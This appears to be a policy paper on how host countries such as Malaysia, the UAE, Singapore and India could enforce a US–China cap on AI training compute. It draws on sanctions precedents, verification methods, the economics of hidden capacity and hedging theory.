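Suppose an operator in Johor leases a hall to a Singaporean cloud company. The cloud company rents 2,000 chips to an Indonesian firm, which lets a Chinese developer use them. The operator's contract names only the Singaporean company. Even if the operator learned about the Indonesian firm, it might find that a Cayman Islands holding company owned the firm. Mako notes that such ownership structures often change through mergers and reorganizations, so a check that was correct in January could be wrong by June.

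Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that developers can also hide by dividing a training run among several clusters, so that no single supplier sees its full size, and by using VPNs to disguise where they are. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but they are technically able to. A cap would therefore be more effective if the duty to check fell on the company that owns the chips and grants access to them, rather than on the owner of the building.

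Under a strict cap, even quite small developers could matter. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and considers that far too few chips to train a new frontier model. But running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could reach the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six days.

Electricity meters can't settle the question either. The newer Nvidia rack used in the earlier cost example draws up to 140 kilowatts for 72 chips, and an older server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2. If cooling adds 40 percent to both, a site that uses 10 megawatts could contain:

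10,000 ÷ (140 × 1.4 ÷ 72) ≈ 3,700 Blackwell chips, or about 8,500 H100-equivalents

10,000 ÷ (10.2 × 1.4 ÷ 8) ≈ 5,600 H100s

A data center drawing a given amount of power could contain AI chips running at full power, a larger number running below full power, or only ordinary servers. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites Tom's Hardware, a technology site, as calling it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone.

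Power data can expose a false declaration. A company that had declared 1,000 chips would have to explain a 10-megawatt load, which is far more than 1,000 chips would need. Large training runs may also leave a recognizable pattern in power use, because thousands of chips pause and resume together. But operators can smooth out those swings by using batteries or giving the chips filler work.

### The Khan network

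Malaysia and the UAE have already had to deal with a foreign customer who used their companies for a banned project. In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. The parts came from a network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program.

Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company controlled by the prime minister's son, had made the parts. It produced more than 25,000 of them for a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, according to Fox News' *Police: Khan Sold Iran Nuke Equipment for $3M*. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, had negotiated the contract. Scomi said it did not know what the parts were for, CBS News reported.

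Malaysia acted quickly once foreign agencies gave it names. According to Royal Malaysia Police's *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004), CIA and MI6 officers met the head of the police Special Branch on November 10, 2003, and the police cooperated with the International Atomic Energy Agency before publishing their findings the following February. The authorities concluded that Tahir had misled Scomi's executives. They arrested him under a security law that allowed detention without trial, according to Malaysiakini's *Japans nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*. Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law under which to prosecute him.

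Tahir also had a company in Dubai, SMB Computers, which the White House called a front for Khan's network, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Nukes 'R' Us*. Both countries were slow to pass export-control laws. The UAE passed its law in August 2007, several months after the US Commerce Department had proposed a special category for countries through which traders often diverted goods. The lower house of Malaysia's Parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, days before the prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The timing suggests American pressure mattered in both cases.

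Malaysia now controls AI chip exports under a clause of its Strategic Trade Act 2010. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) explains that the clause covers unlisted goods that a company knows or suspects someone will misuse. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) says the controls are meant to restrict chips that could help make weapons of mass destruction. A prosecutor would have trouble applying the clause to a company that had trained an ordinary language model.

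The Khan case suggests that hosts would help investigate a violation someone else had found, but might take years to build a system for finding violations themselves. Malaysia's trade minister still wants evidence from abroad. In November 2026, he asked for shipping documents before acting on claims that data center tenants had re-exported chips, saying "We cannot simply accuse," according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. That is reasonable for a government, but a developer could finish a banned training run before the documents arrived.

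### Sanctions on Iran and Russia in the UAE

Dubai has long been a center for trade with Iran. In June 2010 the Security Council tightened its sanctions over Iran's nuclear program, and within weeks the UAE's central bank froze 41 accounts linked to people and companies on the UN list. Under an American law enacted that July, foreign banks could lose access to the US financial system if they did certain business with Iran. In December 2011, under American pressure, Dubai's Noor Islamic Bank stopped handling Iranian oil money, which the UN had not banned. Smaller traders were harder to control, and in 2025 the United States was still blacklisting companies in the UAE for moving Iranian oil.

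Russia's veto prevents the Security Council from imposing sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The UAE imposed none of its own, and its trade with Russia grew by about two-thirds in 2022. It also licensed a branch of Russia's MTS Bank. The United States and Britain blacklisted the bank in February 2023, and the UAE's central bank cancelled the license the next month. In December 2023 the United States threatened foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry, and some Emirati banks then closed or suspended accounts linked to Russian trade.

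### India and the oil price cap

From December 5, 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia let their shippers and insurers handle Russian crude only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. India did not join. It got about 2 percent of its imported crude from Russia before the war and more than a third in 2023, often at a discount.

Indian refiners could buy Russian oil without evading the cap. Its designers wanted the oil to keep flowing at a lower price, and refiners could legally pay more than $60 a barrel if they used ships and insurers from countries that had not joined the cap. But this option made the cap much weaker, because Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers with obscure owners, and Indian refiners bought the oil those tankers delivered.

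The American tariff penalty of August 2025 did not stop India from buying Russian oil. It hurt Indian exporters of clothing and jewelry, while refiners kept the benefit of cheap oil. In October the United States blacklisted Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. Reliance, which had a long-term contract with Rosneft, stopped importing Russian crude for its export refinery on November 20. Other Indian refiners kept buying from sellers that were not blacklisted, so India's imports of Russian oil fell but did not end.

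### UN sanctions on North Korea

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea legally bound both Singapore and Malaysia, but neither country found every violation. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. Singapore prosecuted Chinpo Shipping, which had paid for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal, and won a sanctions conviction in 2015. The High Court overturned it in 2017 because prosecutors had not shown that the payment could have helped North Korea's nuclear program, but Chinpo's separate conviction for sending money without a license stood.

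A cap could require a license for every large cluster, since proving that a company had no license is easier than reconstructing what its chips had computed. Singapore took a similar approach to North Korea when it banned all trade with the country in November 2017. Two years later, a court sentenced a company director to almost three years in prison for supplying luxury goods to North Korea. Because the ban was complete, prosecutors had less to prove than they would have under a ban only on helping a weapons program.

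In Malaysia, a network of companies called Glocom sold North Korean military radios for years. After UN investigators described the business in a 2017 report, Malaysia dissolved companies linked to it. In 2021 Malaysia extradited a North Korean businessman to the United States to face money-laundering charges. North Korea broke off diplomatic relations, but it traded so little with Malaysia that the break did Malaysia little harm.

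### When hosts complied

Hosts complied fastest when Washington or the UN named a company and the people who had to act feared losing access to dollars. Noor Islamic Bank and Reliance each had much to lose in the United States and could stop a particular kind of business. A general duty to prevent evasion produced much less compliance, because officials had to look for offenders and local traders earned money from the customers they would have had to refuse.

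A legal basis at the UN was not necessary for compliance and did not guarantee it. Noor's decision went beyond what UN sanctions required, and Glocom operated despite them. But UN sanctions did affect what governments would do. Singapore jailed people for trading with North Korea, while the UAE and India never made it a crime to trade with Russia, which was not under UN sanctions.

The evidence is biased because it leaves out evasion that nobody discovered. Compliance may also look better than it was, because a bank that closes an account can't show where the customer went next.

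A host would therefore probably cut off a developer or operator that both the United States and China had named, especially if the host's banks faced penalties for continuing to serve it. The host would be much less likely to discover violations on its own, so negotiators could leave detection mainly to international inspectors and ask hosts to admit the inspectors and disconnect the companies they identified.

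Malaysian officials have been unusually clear that their country recognizes only sanctions imposed through the United Nations. The foreign minister told Parliament this in March 2022, when asked about Russia (Malay Mail, 2022). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim repeated the position in November 2023 in response to an American bill aimed at foreign supporters of Hamas (The Star, *PM: M’sia only recognises UN Security Council sanctions*, 2023). In May 2024 the home minister told the US Treasury's top sanctions official the same thing (The Star, *Malaysia only recognises sanctions imposed by UN Security Council, says Saifuddin*, 2024). US officials were worried about money reaching Iran through Malaysia, and the minister said they had respected his position (Free Malaysia Today, *We don’t recognise sanctions by individual nations, says home minister*, 2024).

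Malaysia can say that it does not recognize American sanctions while expecting companies to protect themselves from them. When MITI introduced the chip permit, it told companies to meet the international obligations that applied to them "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". Secondary sanctions punish companies in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. By November 2026 the trade minister was telling data centers to follow American rules or leave. This approach works as long as companies fear American penalties, but it gives the police no law to enforce against a company that doesn't.

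### Turning the cap into a Security Council resolution

The United States and China could remove this objection by taking their agreement to the Security Council. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, the UN Charter lets it require all UN members to take measures against that threat. Article 25 obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions, even if they had no vote. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

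United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 is the closest model for a resolution on AI. The Council passed it unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. It required every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, transit and financing that could help them. It did not name Khan or impose sanctions on a particular country. A resolution on AI could require every state to license data centers above a certain size, admit inspectors and stop training runs over the limit.

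The Council has also bound a third country to an agreement between two great powers. On September 14, 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Thirteen days later, Resolution 2118 required Syria to carry it out. But Syria had already agreed to give up the weapons, and inspectors later found that its declarations were incomplete.

Russia, France and the United Kingdom could each veto a Security Council resolution on the cap. Russia has few advanced AI chips, so a limit would restrict it little now and would hold back its rivals. It could still demand something for its vote, such as relief from sanctions. France has a leading AI company, Mistral, and ambitious data center plans, so it would have good reason to oppose a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP. The United Kingdom would probably follow the United States on a high limit but might want to help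 run the inspections. If all five permanent members supported the resolution, it would still need votes from four of the ten elected members.

A UN Security Council resolution would bring the cap within Malaysia's stated policy and meet Singapore's objection to enforcing unilateral controls. It would also give officials powers they now lack. Singapore's United Nations Act of 2001 lets ministers issue regulations to carry out the Council's decisions, and India has had a similar law since 1947. Malaysia has used its Strategic Trade Act to carry out UN restrictions on goods, though it might need new legislation to regulate computing. Ministers would also find a UN obligation easier to defend at home than an American instruction.

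India might obey such a resolution while disputing the Council's right to pass it. In 2004 it objected to the Council making general laws for the world and said it would not accept duties from treaties it had not signed. A year later, India's Parliament cited Resolution 1540 in a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But India already wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists, and the resolution did not restrict its own arsenal. A cap would limit India's own models, so its compliance in 2005 is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

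Resolution 1540 also shows that a binding duty may achieve little by itself. It sets no penalty for states that fail to pass the required laws, and Malaysia took six years to pass its main law. A cap would need deadlines measured in months, help for regulators with few staff, and a list of companies that hosts had to cut off.

A resolution would also give each power a veto over later enforcement. If it had no expiry date, neither the United States nor China could repeal it without the other's consent, so hosts would remain bound even if one power stopped complying. But the power that had broken the cap could veto new penalties and, if inspections needed regular renewal, end them by vetoing that too. In March 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, though the sanctions stayed in force.

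### Goods and rented services

A skeptic could object that these precedents mostly involve goods, and that a government able to seize goods might still be unable to control a service. Customs officers can open a crate of centrifuge parts or stop a tanker, but a Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor moves only data across the border. When the lease ends, the chips stay in the data center and may hold no trace of what they computed.

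However, governments have already applied sanctions to services. The oil price cap worked through shipping and insurance, Noor Islamic Bank handled payments, and Chinpo paid a canal fee. The US remote-access rule covers rented compute, though it is still untested. Computing services also depend on a building full of expensive machines. A government can disconnect those machines without proving what every user did, so in that respect a cluster of 100,000 chips is easier to stop than a money transfer.

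The objection is stronger when it comes to detecting violations. For that, hosts have depended heavily on banks, which notice large payments more reliably than small ones. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak. The cost of reaching two possible limits would be:

10^24 FLOP: about 694,000 chip-hours × $2.50 ≈ $1.7 million

10^27 FLOP: about 694 million chip-hours × $2.50 ≈ $1.7 billion

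Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a host could rely on its banks for much of the enforcement, because a bank would examine a $1.7 billion contract closely and probably ask who the final customer was. Enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors or checks by the companies that own the chips, because a bank would have little reason to question a $1.7 million contract, especially if the developer divided the payments among several suppliers.

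## Selling hidden capacity to one side

A host government may fail to find a violation because it can't, because it prefers not to, or because it arranged the violation itself. In each case a developer gets undeclared compute beyond the cap, and a satellite image of the data center would look the same. But how the other power could fairly respond would depend greatly on which of these was true.

### Three kinds of involvement

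A government arranges hidden capacity when its officials agree with a foreign power, or with one of its companies, to leave chips out of the register. Proof would be an action by officials, such as telling inspectors to skip a site, approving imports without recording them, or accepting a concession soon after the chips arrived. State ownership makes it harder to judge whether the government was responsible. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun is both the national security adviser and the head of G42, so an outsider could not easily tell G42's decisions from the government's.

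A government looks away when officials have good reason to suspect a particular site but do not investigate it. The evidence would be a dated warning, perhaps from a bank or another government, after which officials neither visited the site nor questioned its operator.

If officials don't know who the users are, investigators would find that the records were incomplete, that no law required anyone to report them, and that nobody had warned the government. The officials would probably also act fairly quickly once someone named a user.

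Malaysia mostly fits this last description. In November its trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China, The Straits Times reports. Officials were also looking at company counts, which don't show who uses the capacity. The central bank governor said that China accounted for only 13 percent of 120 data center companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom* (2026). Analysts cited by The Business Times link 30 to 45 percent of capacity to Chinese demand, which could be true even if the governor's figure is right.

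Some of Malaysia's conduct looks more like choosing not to investigate. On November 12 the trade minister, Johari, said that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported AI chips and later re-exported them. The same day he said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). But he may not have known whether Speedmatrix was one of those parties, and his ministry was checking with customs a day later.

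Malaysia had known since mid-2025 about reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with training data, some 4.8 petabytes of it according to Seer and Tseng in *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, and rented Nvidia servers. More than a year later, it had still not required operators to name their users. The renting was legal in Malaysia, but if a cap made some of it illegal, continuing not to ask who the users were would amount to ignoring violations. Seer and Tseng describe Malaysia as courted by both powers and keen to do business with each, which gives it a reason not to ask.

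No published evidence shows that any of the five host governments has arranged secret compute for either power. This is weak reassurance, because a successful arrangement would leave little evidence and there is no cap to break yet. According to The Straits Times, Malaysia's second finance minister said in November that the country had not approved the shipments in question, but a government would say that in any of the three cases.

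Malaysia's planned disclosure law would make it harder for the government to claim it did not know what its data centers contained. But Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. Without such reports and inspections, Malaysia could have a register and still not know what was in its data centers.

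### When a government would gain

A government that arranges hidden capacity gains, on average, if:

income it keeps + favor from the power it helps > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

All of these are yearly amounts. Suppose the hidden cluster has the computing power of 100,000 H100s, rents for $2 per chip-hour and is in use 80 percent of the time:

100,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ $1.4 billion

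If the state keeps 10 percent, through taxes and its power company, it earns $140 million. For the loss, take CIMB's worst case for the November rule, 0.19 percent of Malaysia's GDP. Malaysia's GDP is about $547 billion, so the loss is about $1.04 billion. The break-even chance of exposure is then:

$140 million ÷ $1.04 billion ≈ 13 percent a year

Two dollars an hour is now a low price for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals in mid-October were at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so customers paid roughly $2 at the start of the year. At $2.74, the state's 10 percent share comes to $192 million, and the break-even chance rises to 18 percent.

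Even $192 million is a small gain for a government that would be risking its chip supply. Malaysia expects federal revenue of RM363.6 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia unveils tax relief measures, wider income reforms* (2026). The hidden cluster would add about 0.2 percent to that.

The real gain would probably be smaller still, because the host could earn most of this rent legally. If the cap limited only training, the same chips could run finished models for ordinary customers. The hidden deal would then add only what the buyer paid above the market rate. Prices inside China do not yet suggest a large premium. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports a bid of 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server, or about $2.20 per chip-hour at eight chips to a server and 7 yuan to the dollar. But that bidder wanted at most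 32 servers, and a developer that could not legally train a large model anywhere might pay a far higher rate for 100,000 chips.

A favor from the buyer's government could be worth much more than the rent. Malaysia had a trade surplus of RM98 billion (about $24 billion) with the United States in 2025, so it exported at least that much there. If Washington cut its tariff on $24 billion of Malaysian goods by nine percentage points, duties would fall by about $2.2 billion a year, though American buyers would get part of the benefit. Nine points is the gap between the 19 percent tariff Malaysia once accepted and the 10 percent tariff that replaced it.

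The table varies the state's share, the favor and the loss, and holds rent at $2.74. The larger loss, five times CIMB's worst case, represents a host losing its chip supply for years.

| State's share of rent | Income kept | Favor | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $192 million | None | $1.04 billion | 18% |
| 20% | $384 million | None | $1.04 billion | 37% |
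| 10% | $192 million | $500 million | $1.04 billion | 67% |
| 10% | $192 million | $2.2 billion | $1.04 billion | Gains even if exposure is certain |
| 10% | $192 million | None | $5.2 billion | 4% |
| 10% | $192 million | $2.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 46% |
| None | None | $2.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 42% |

With the larger loss, removing the rent lowers the break-even chance from 46 to 42 percent, while removing the favor lowers it to 4 percent. A state that owned the chips, as a Gulf state might through its investment fund, could keep a much larger share of the rent, but it would also give up more legal rent, so the premium would still determine its gain. A buyer that paid double the market rate would in effect be paying for the favor in cash.

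The calculation compares the state's income with a loss to the whole country. Malaysia's federal revenue is about 16 percent of GDP, so a $1.04 billion fall in GDP would cost the treasury only about $170 million. Ministers who cared only about the treasury would take the $192 million even if they were sure to be caught. Most governments would also worry about jobs, banks and the next election.

A host that provided hidden capacity in return for a favor could not complain in public if the other government broke its secret promise, and the favor would probably end if the deal were exposed. A careful host would want something it could keep, such as chips or weapons already delivered.

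A government that knows about a hidden arrangement but ignores it would find it hard to ask for a favor in return, because it denies knowing. It would gain only the rent, but it could blame the company if the arrangement became public. In the Megaspeed case, Washington blacklisted seven companies but no part of Malaysia's government. Officials who don't know about an arrangement aren't weighing the risk of exposure, so it is more useful to ask how much they spend on finding out.

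The chance of exposure is unknown. Megaspeed took its present name in 2023, and American authorities were investigating it by late 2024, which suggests a yearly chance well above 18 percent for a very large buyer of Nvidia chips. But the record omits companies that were never caught, so the true chance may be lower.

### What the cluster could train

At 40 percent of its peak speed, the same cluster could perform in 100 days:

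100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The hidden run would use about 350 times as much computation as the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. It would also be about 70 to 90 times as large as the training runs for two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for which they cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The largest widely published estimate of training compute is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The hidden cluster would need around 145 days to match it. Today's biggest runs are probably larger, since Grok 4 is nearly a year and a half old and leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, twelve times the hidden cluster's capacity.

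Without a cap, 100,000 chips would not put a developer ahead of the leading American companies. Under a strict cap they might, because everyone else would have stopped far below the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP that the cluster could perform in 100 days. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow that 100-day run, and the cluster would need about ten months to exceed the limit. If the cap limited total compute, the cluster would add about 2 percent to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates China has.

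The same cluster would also become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same computing power. The treaty they propose would also restrict research into these improvements, but a cap on computing power alone would not.

### Chinese and American buyers

A Chinese buyer would need American-designed chips for a cluster this size, at least for the next few years. Washington can refuse to license them and can sometimes trace them afterward, as Gigabyte did with the rack in Shanghai. It can also learn who uses the chips from banks that ask their data center clients. If Washington found the cluster, it could stop new deliveries to the host within weeks.

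A host government would therefore be likely to get caught and would lose a lot if it did, so Beijing would have to offer it a great deal. A Chinese developer could more easily deal with a private company that hid the real customer from the host government. ChinaTalk says compute already reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries that seem innocuous. Chinese cheating in a host state would thus most likely happen without the government's knowledge.

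A host also has less to fear if Washington doesn't enforce its own rules, and ChinaTalk describes enforcement as uncertain. A week after the November rule, Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage.

An American buyer could use a site it already runs abroad. It could usually bring chips into Malaysia without a shipping license, and the monthly reports on them would go to the US Commerce Department, not to Beijing. The Business Times reports that analysts at Kenanga already expect Malaysia to benefit from hyperscalers that face restrictions on building in the United States. A cap on American territory would be another such restriction. The buyer could honestly declare the building and most of its chips and still train a model there that broke the limit. It could do this without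 the host government's help or knowledge.

### Would Washington punish a host for helping it?

If the American government had arranged the capacity itself, it would draw attention to its own violation by punishing the host. In a rough precedent, Poland let the CIA secretly hold prisoners at a Polish intelligence base in 2002 and 2003. Journalists began to uncover the CIA's prisons in Eastern Europe in 2005. The United States never punished Poland for its help, but it did not protect Poland from others either. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible and ordered it to compensate two of the prisoners.

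If an American company had cheated without permission, Washington might punish the company, and perhaps the host, to persuade Beijing that the agreement still worked. Congress could also reveal what an administration wanted to keep quiet. The public learned from a House disclosure on November 19 that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million chips. A host would also have to worry that the next president might not feel bound by a secret promise.

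Otherwise Beijing would have to impose the punishment, and it would first need evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that a country can use without the suspect's consent: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper discusses governments in general, but China would find it harder than the United States to use several of these methods against an American site in Malaysia.

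Beijing could see from satellite images that an American data center campus in Johor had grown, but not what its chips were being used for. The American government has long tracked its exports. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks how foreign buyers use American defense equipment. China does not export Nvidia's chips and has no comparable right to ask where they went. Chinese lenders are the largest source of finance for China-linked data centers, so they would learn much more about ByteDance's suppliers than about Microsoft's.

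Insiders might be Beijing's best source of information. A big data center employs engineers, contractors and guards, some of whom will change jobs. One project manager left a China-linked computing firm in Johor in October and had spoken to The Straits Times by November. A whistleblower would probably need protection and a good reason to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million.

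An inspection would reveal more, but the host would have to allow it. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors would probably also need chips that log their own activity to detect a banned training run. American companies design most of those chips, so China would have to trust logs produced by American hardware or help design the logging.

Helping an American buyer would therefore be much safer for a host than helping a Chinese one, but the American buyer would need the host less. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of US data center capacity by the end of 2026. The hidden cluster would need about 0.2 percent of that. A government determined to cheat could use a site at home without sharing the secret with foreign officials.

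### Would hidden capacity undo a cap?

The best argument against expecting hidden sales is that they are a poor way to cheat. The cheating power would have to trust a foreign government, the site's operator and probably a bank, any of which might reveal the deal, and the cluster it gained would be small compared with what both powers already have. A Chinese developer that wanted to catch up could also try to steal an American model or train its own on that model's answers. ChinaTalk says it is unclear whether attempts at theft will increase as Chinese firms lose rented compute. For most hosts, the rent is too small to justify the risk. Negotiators with limited time would do better to focus on large undeclared sites inside the United States and China.

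However, a single hidden training run might be enough to give a country a meaningful advantage. Wasil and colleagues say that good verification should give warning before that happens. The American investigation of Megaspeed began in late 2024 and was still open in late November 2026, by which time a developer could have finished seven of the cluster's 100-day runs one after another. Once the developer had downloaded the finished model, it would still have the model even if the chips in Johor were switched off.

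Suspicion could also undermine the cap even if nobody had cheated. If Beijing could not check what American companies were training in Malaysia or the Gulf, Chinese leaders might assume they were exceeding the cap and look for hidden capacity of their own. American intelligence would have a fair chance of noticing, which would give Washington a reason to leave the agreement.

The argument that hidden capacity is a minor risk is convincing for a limit of 10^27 FLOP or a loose limit on total compute, where 100,000 chips change little. It fails for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which those chips could exceed in about seven hours. Under that limit, inspectors would have to be inside the data centers, including the ones American companies own abroad, before the chips were switched on.

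## Hedging and a host's own bargaining power

Host governments could also offer to enforce the cap in return for something they want. Most have experience getting benefits from both the United States and China, which political scientists call hedging.

### What hedging means

Cheng-Chwee Kuik of the National University of Malaysia, who developed much of the theory of hedging, also headed the team that wrote Malaysia's first Defence White Paper in 2020. His *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* defines hedging as a search for insurance by a country that has a lot at stake and cannot predict what the great powers will do. Such a country actively signals that it takes no side and spreads its economic and security ties widely. It also adopts policies that partly offset each other, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another, so that it always has something to fall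 back on.

Hedging differs from neutrality because a hedger builds ties with both rivals, while a neutral country can stay out of the rivalry. Balancing means siding fully with one power against another, mainly through alliances and weapons, as Kuik says Australia does with the United States against China. Bandwagoning means siding with a rising or threatening power for profit or safety. Alignment is the general term for a country's position among the powers, so Kuik treats hedging as one kind of alignment.

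Other scholars define hedging differently, and Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) call its meaning "deeply contested". Kuik counts the UAE as a hedger, but Simón and Figiaconi (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, reserve the term for countries that have about equally close security ties with the United States and China, or none with either. The UAE hosts American troops, so by that standard it has sided with the United States and only trades with China. Kuik's broader definition suits computing power better, because most of the ties involved are commercial.

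Governments almost never say that they are hedging. Kuik explains that the word sounds two-faced, and that announcing the policy would show a power that the country distrusts it. A host that was bargaining over the cap would probably not say so either, and might just be slow to issue inspectors' visas.

Hedging can bring a host insurance and better terms, but under different conditions. Insurance is worth having whenever the future is uncertain. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik 2026) concludes that outside conditions mostly explain whether a country hedges, while domestic politics explains how. According to UKM, Kuik's university, those outside conditions are how certain the country is about its main threat and about its main ally's support. To get better terms, however, a host needs the two powers to want different things from it, because it gains nothing from Beijing by refusing Washington if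 Beijing wanted the same thing.

### If the powers keep, doubt or break the cap

As long as both powers kept the cap, both would ask a host to register its chips and admit inspectors, so it could not play one off against the other. South Africa was in a similar position in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and both pressed South Africa not to test. It abandoned the site within weeks, but the joint pressure did not stop it from going on to build six bombs in secret.

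A host would still have some room to bargain over details on which the United States and China disagreed. China might want the cap to count chips by where they are located, while the United States might want to count them by who uses them. Both would also have views on whose inspectors could enter which buildings. The host would still have reason to hedge, since the agreement might not last.

If the United States and China suspected each other, the host would have more to offer them. Each power would want to learn about the other's tenants while keeping information about its own tenants private. Malaysia could offer Washington its records on Chinese users and Beijing its records on American users, or it could promise either government not to share records on that country's users. Malaysia has few such records now, so keeping better ones would increase both its bargaining power and its ability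 to enforce the cap.

Suspicion would help a host only up to a point. Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails*, argues that small countries hedge most easily when the great powers' strength and intentions are unclear. Once the powers openly work against each other, they press smaller countries to take sides, and those countries need a protector they can call on and leaders who judge the danger well. Korolev compares Georgia and Ukraine, where hedging failed, with Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, where it has mostly lasted. Georgia's leaders wrongly thought Russia's army was too backward to invade in 2008. Five cases are too few to prove the theory, and Korolev calls them only "plausibility probes", but they are a reason not to assume that more rivalry always means better offers.

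The host would therefore do best while the powers distrusted each other but still wanted the agreement to survive. If one of them left, it would make demands of the host instead of offers. Suppose China quit and kept training AI models in Johor. Washington would tell Malaysia to disconnect the Chinese developers, Beijing would tell it not to, and either choice would offend one of them. Most hosts would probably follow Washington because they need American chips. If the United States quit instead, China would ask hosts to restrict American companies, and most would probably refuse for the same reason.

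Australia shows that a country can stop hedging without cutting trade. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* traces Australia's move from hedging to balancing, yet China remained the country's largest export market. A host that expelled Chinese developers might likewise keep selling China palm oil or crude oil. But Australia could do this partly because it already had an alliance with the United States, which Malaysia and India lack.

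### What a host can charge

A host's bargaining power depends on what it would cost others to replace its sites and electricity, what else the host could do with them, and which side can wait longer. The rack in the earlier cost example costs its owner $1.2 million a year in depreciation and interest, even when it is switched off. Ignoring freight, moving it out of Johor would cost the owner:

With a powered building ready elsewhere, 3 months idle: $1.2 million × 0.25 = $300,000

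With no building ready, 18 months idle: $1.2 million × 1.5 = $1.8 million

In the second case, the host could demand up to six times as much before the owner preferred to leave. New construction in Thailand or Texas would therefore weaken Malaysia's bargaining position even if nothing changed in Johor.

Countries that host military bases have long bargained in a similar way. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that countries such as Portugal and Spain got so much from the United States partly because Washington believed it needed them. Portugal, for example, controlled an air base in the Azores. When the lease was due to expire in 1962, the Kennedy administration softened its criticism of Portuguese rule in Africa.

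Keohane also found that small allies worked through friendly parts of the American government and through private interests. James's *Influencing the United States* updates Keohane's list to bargaining, lobbying (including by emigrants) and building political and institutional bonds. India used lobbying in 2008, when Indian-American groups pressed Congress to approve the US–India nuclear deal. Host states could recruit Microsoft, Oracle or Nvidia as allies, since these companies have their own reasons to want favorable terms. Host states would have far fewer openings in Beijing, where there is no independent legislature to lobby.

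Kyrgyzstan twice raised the rent on an American air base, first after the United States lost an alternative base and again after Russia made a rival offer. The United States had supplied its war in Afghanistan from Manas in Kyrgyzstan and from K2 in Uzbekistan. After Uzbekistan closed K2 in 2005, Kyrgyzstan asked for a hundred times its previous rent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Promise and Perils of Foreign Bases*. Kyrgyzstan settled in 2006 for $17.4 million a year, up from about $2 million. In 2009 Russia offered it more than $2 billion in aid and loans, and the Kyrgyz government said it would close Manas. The United States kept the base open by raising the rent to $60 million, then left in 2014 as the war wound down.

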